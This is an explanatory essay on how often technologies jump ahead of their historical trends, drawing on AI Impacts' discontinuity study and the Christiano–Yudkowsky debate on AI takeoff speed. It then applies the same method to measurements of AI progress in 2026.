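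The Fairey Delta 2 flight is a more convincing discontinuity than most of the others AI Impacts found. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities, which came from 63 events because one event can cause a jump on several metrics. Grace (2020) judged that only 15 of the events were robust. Ten of these each represented more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph. The Fairey Delta 2 is one of the five moderate ones, along with the warship HMS Warrior (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), some pellets shot into space in 1957 and the Burj Khalifa (2009). The remaining 48 events were at least ten years ahead of their calculated trends, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

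### Why the counts are only a loose upper bound

AI Impacts searched for likely examples of jumps and in 2015 offered a bounty for suggestions, so a technology with a dramatic reputation was much more likely to get onto the list than one that improved quietly. A random sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer jumps. AI Impacts therefore describes its results as at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Even this bound may not hold, because AI Impacts studied some trends for short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

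Nuño Sempere, who looked into ship sizes independently, made the same point in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He had noticed the SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, because it was surprising, so he thought it was weak evidence of how often such jumps happen. He suggested working through a list of the branches of engineering instead. When readers of Grace's post raised the problem, the AI Impacts team agreed that a random sample would have supported much stronger conclusions. Readers also asked for more cases from outside the West, and the team replied that data from before about 1700 or 1800 were often too poor to establish a trend.

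The 38 trends also overlap. Four of the ten largest robust events came from three closely related measures of how fast people, messages and weapons could cross the Atlantic.

On average, Grace found 0.001 large robust discontinuities per trend per year. At that rate, a given trend would have about a 2 percent chance of having one over a twenty-year period. The rate may be too low for modern technology, since most of the jumps came after 1800 and some of the trends go back much further. Air speed adds no large discontinuities to the count, because its jump equaled only 19 years of progress at the previous rate and a large discontinuity requires at least 100.

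### The same aircraft measured differently

Aeroplanes produced a much larger jump in 1919 on a different metric, the speed of passenger crossings of the Atlantic. That June, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the ocean in a modified bomber that averaged 106 knots. AI Impacts put this 351 years ahead of the previous trend, which ocean liners had set.

The bomber averaged about 122 mph, which was not especially fast for an aeroplane, as the official air speed record reached 171 mph eight months later. Grace's explanation is that aeroplanes could not compete until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The Wright Flyer's top speed was about 30 mph, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. Instead, aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without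 affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that progress showed up in the record at once when their range was long enough.

Something similar happened with supersonic flight. Concorde averaged 1,035 knots (about 1,191 mph) across the Atlantic in 1973, only 5 percent faster than Peter Twiss had flown over his nine-mile course in 1956. AI Impacts measured a 19-year discontinuity for each record. The SR-71 crossed at 1,569 knots in 1974, 21 years ahead of the trend, although its official air speed record two years later was about ten years behind its trend. AI Impacts suspected that people were paying less attention to Atlantic records by then, and it found no such records for the fifteen years before Concorde.

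A jump on one metric may result from steady progress on another. Grace noted that someone following rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the roughly 500-year jump of 1957, when the first intercontinental missile greatly increased the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. A ballistic missile has to fly extremely fast to get that far, so any rocket with that range would be much faster than an aeroplane.

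The number of discontinuities in land speed records depends on how the trend is divided. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds no discontinuity of more than ten years when a single straight line is fitted to the whole history, but four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, when several shorter lines are used. Progress had slowed to 1.8 mph a year before jet-powered cars took over, so the jet cars look more exceptional against recent progress than against the long-run average. For air speed, using a more recent trend has the opposite effect, and a later start makes the Fairey jump smaller.

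The land speed list depended on a rulebook too. Craig Breedlove drove a three-wheeled jet car at 407 mph in 1963, but the rules required four wheels and an engine that turned them. In December 1964, the governing bodies agreed to recognise any vehicle that ran on wheels. The rules for aviation's main speed record were never relaxed in the same way for rocket planes.

### Does a jump mean faster progress afterwards?

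After the jet cars arrived, the land speed record rose by 164 mph a year through 1965. Grace saw this pattern in many of the cases. She counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If the relationship is real, she wrote, anyone who sees a jump should consider further fast progress much more likely. She called this a quick observation that needed checking before anyone relied on it, and warned that her numbers might be a bit off.

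There is some reason to expect the pattern even if jumps don't themselves speed up progress. When progress accelerates, AI Impacts compares the first fast gain with the old, slow trend, so that gain is more likely to count as a discontinuity.

Forecasters most need to know the chance that a jump will lead to faster progress, which the 14 out of 15 figure also doesn't measure. That chance could be much lower for any particular jump. Twenty trends had jumps, but in six of them no jump coincided with a sharp change in the pace of progress. The twenty trends averaged more than four jumps each, and Grace required only one of a trend's jumps to coincide with a change.

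Air speed fits Grace's pattern, but only for about nine years after the Fairey flight. The tallest structures are a more extreme case. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### AI Impacts, Christiano and Yudkowsky on AI takeoff

AI Impacts approached the question of a leap in AI by asking first how often technologies jump in general, and then whether there was a good reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, to be different. It thought jumps were very rare and found none of the arguments for an exception convincing, though it considered the question open.

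One argument for sudden progress is that intelligence may depend on a single simple idea, so whoever finds it will suddenly have a far better system. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. Another argument is that humans achieved vastly more than other apes after a short period of evolution. AI Impacts answered that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are now good at, and that somebody who did aim for human-like success could probably build agents that were human-like but somewhat less capable.

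AI Impacts also considered thresholds like the one in the Atlantic case. A slightly better boat may be worth far more if it is the first that can reach the next island. But people who can see a large reward beyond a threshold should be willing to spend heavily to reach it, which would use up much of the gain. Nuclear weapons may be an example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they made explosions cheaper.

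AI Impacts mentioned air speed only in passing, in a footnote that lists "somewhat faster aeroplanes" among the documented jumps that were not very important. The footnote supports the claim that important technologies don't obviously start with larger jumps. At that time the group had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress. By 2020 Grace thought they were more common than she had believed, though still not that common, which somewhat weakens the first part of AI Impacts' case.

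Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who co-founded AI Impacts, had "basically the same idea at the same time", according to AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revived arguments for gradual progress that the economist Robin Hanson had made a decade earlier. Christiano expects what he calls a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be much faster than today's growth, at which the economy takes more than twenty years to double.

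In *arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano argued that the world should change dramatically before anyone has the most powerful systems, because a worse version of something is easier to build and a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. He thought this kind of argument had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued against Hanson in 2008, rejected the second claim in online discussions with Christiano in 2021. He pointed out that a nuclear pile just below the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction is almost identical to one just above it, but behaves completely differently. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. He argued that an AI system could likewise contain nearly all the ideas of its successor and change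 very little. Christiano had already argued in *Takeoff Speeds* that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will aim for it.

He also denied that the lengths of bridges had anything to do with AI, because past bridges can't affect whether an algorithm that reasons as well as a human scientist is within reach. Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher in the discussion, replied that AI Impacts didn't need bridges and AI to be alike in any deep way, because it was asking how often people who are already trying hard to improve something find a way to improve it a lot at once.

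This is a good defence of using history as a starting point, but it also limits how much we can infer from that history. People with no other information should take the low rate of jumps seriously, but those with strong evidence about how AI systems work should give it much less weight. Adding or removing one aeroplane from the data would hardly change their conclusions.

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Cotra discussed the Wright Flyer, but Christiano and Yudkowsky did not base their arguments on air speed records. According to Cotra, Christiano thought the Flyer was a poor prototype and that aviation changed the world only after decades of investment. Yudkowsky emphasised that earlier machines had not flown and then one did. The speed data can't settle this disagreement, because AI Impacts excludes a first move from zero. The data show gradual improvement after 1903, but Yudkowsky could accept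 that and still expect the first AGI to arrive as abruptly as the first flight.

Neither side's view implied certainty about AI. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent. He also conceded that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was evidence against his view. When it appeared in 2017, it matched earlier translation systems with roughly 10 to 100 times less training computation. He had said he would be surprised by a clever idea worth more than a fourfold increase in computation, and he expected such gains to shrink as the field grew.

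Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for future events that would favour one view over the other. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before world economic growth reached a sustained 7 percent a year. Yudkowsky thought that order of events would fit his view better. A proof found with AI came in November 2026, when growth was still far below 7 percent. This favours Yudkowsky only slightly, because one in three is not a low probability and Christiano said the day after giving his estimate that such a proof would not be very surprising.

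### Measuring AI progress in 2026

The calculation that gives 19 years for the Fairey Delta 2 gives a few months for a leading AI model. Epoch AI (November 2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's September analysis of the index found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point gain equals about four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September, when QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported its results on a mathematics test. Fable 5.2 was therefore at most about three months ahead of the trend.

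At the index's rate of 14 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would require a gain of more than 140 points from a single model. A discontinuity that large may be impossible on a single test with a maximum score. If the best systems go from almost nothing to full marks in two years, the scale has no room for ten years of progress at that rate.

One reader of Grace's post objected that measuring jumps in years makes them much harder to find in fast-moving fields. The Atlantic flight of 1919 was about four times as fast as the best liner, which counted as a 351-year jump because liners had improved so slowly. If a technology's performance doubles every year, a fourfold improvement is a two-year jump, and a ten-year jump requires performance about a thousand times better. The reader suggested comparing each technology with the general pace of progress at the time, and suspected that AlexNet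 would then qualify as a jump. AlexNet was the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 helped start the deep learning boom. AI Impacts found that it was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, based on just two years of results.

A ten-year threshold is too high for AI if the aim is to notice changes that would catch people unprepared. Grace described progress in chess programs as so smooth that a 2008 result four years ahead of the trend was eye-catching. A two-year jump could matter a lot to a government that needs three years to pass a law. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms, especially when the trend is only a few years old, but AI Impacts' robustness test would rule out some of them.

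Measuring jumps in years still has an advantage over using multiples of performance, because years show how far wrong a forecast made from the old trend would be. A forecast can also go badly wrong without any large jump. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict company code they had not seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) to calculate that the prediction error, called the loss, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

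This is a change in the rate of progress, and AI Impacts' method might never record it as a discontinuity. Suppose OpenAI trained a better base model every three months at the new pace. Each model would make 21 months of progress at the old rate, which would put it only a year and a half ahead of the trend. After two such gains, AI Impacts could start measuring against a new trend, and the next model would not be ahead of it. But a forecast still based on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would fall another six years behind every year, and would be ten years behind by late 2027 if the new pace continued.
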